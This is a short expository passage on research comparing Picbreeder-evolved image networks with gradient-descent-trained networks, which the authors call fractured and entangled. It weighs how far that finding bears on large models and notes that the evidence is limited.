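Networks with identical outputs can have very different internal structures. In 2025, Kumar, Clune and colleagues compared small networks that each draw one picture by computing a colour for every point. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose which pictures to breed further. Others learned to reproduce the same pictures by gradient descent, the standard training method. In a Picbreeder network that draws a skull, changing one weight could open or close the mouth. Changing a single weight in its trained counterpart tended to distort the picture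 in less meaningful ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks fractured, because they compute one feature in several unconnected places, and entangled, because unrelated features interfere.

They propose that large models may have the same defect, which could make it harder for them to generalise and learn. Their evidence comes from a few pictures and very small networks. Shai and colleagues regard the factored representations they found as a reason for optimism, but those come from small transformers and synthetic data.
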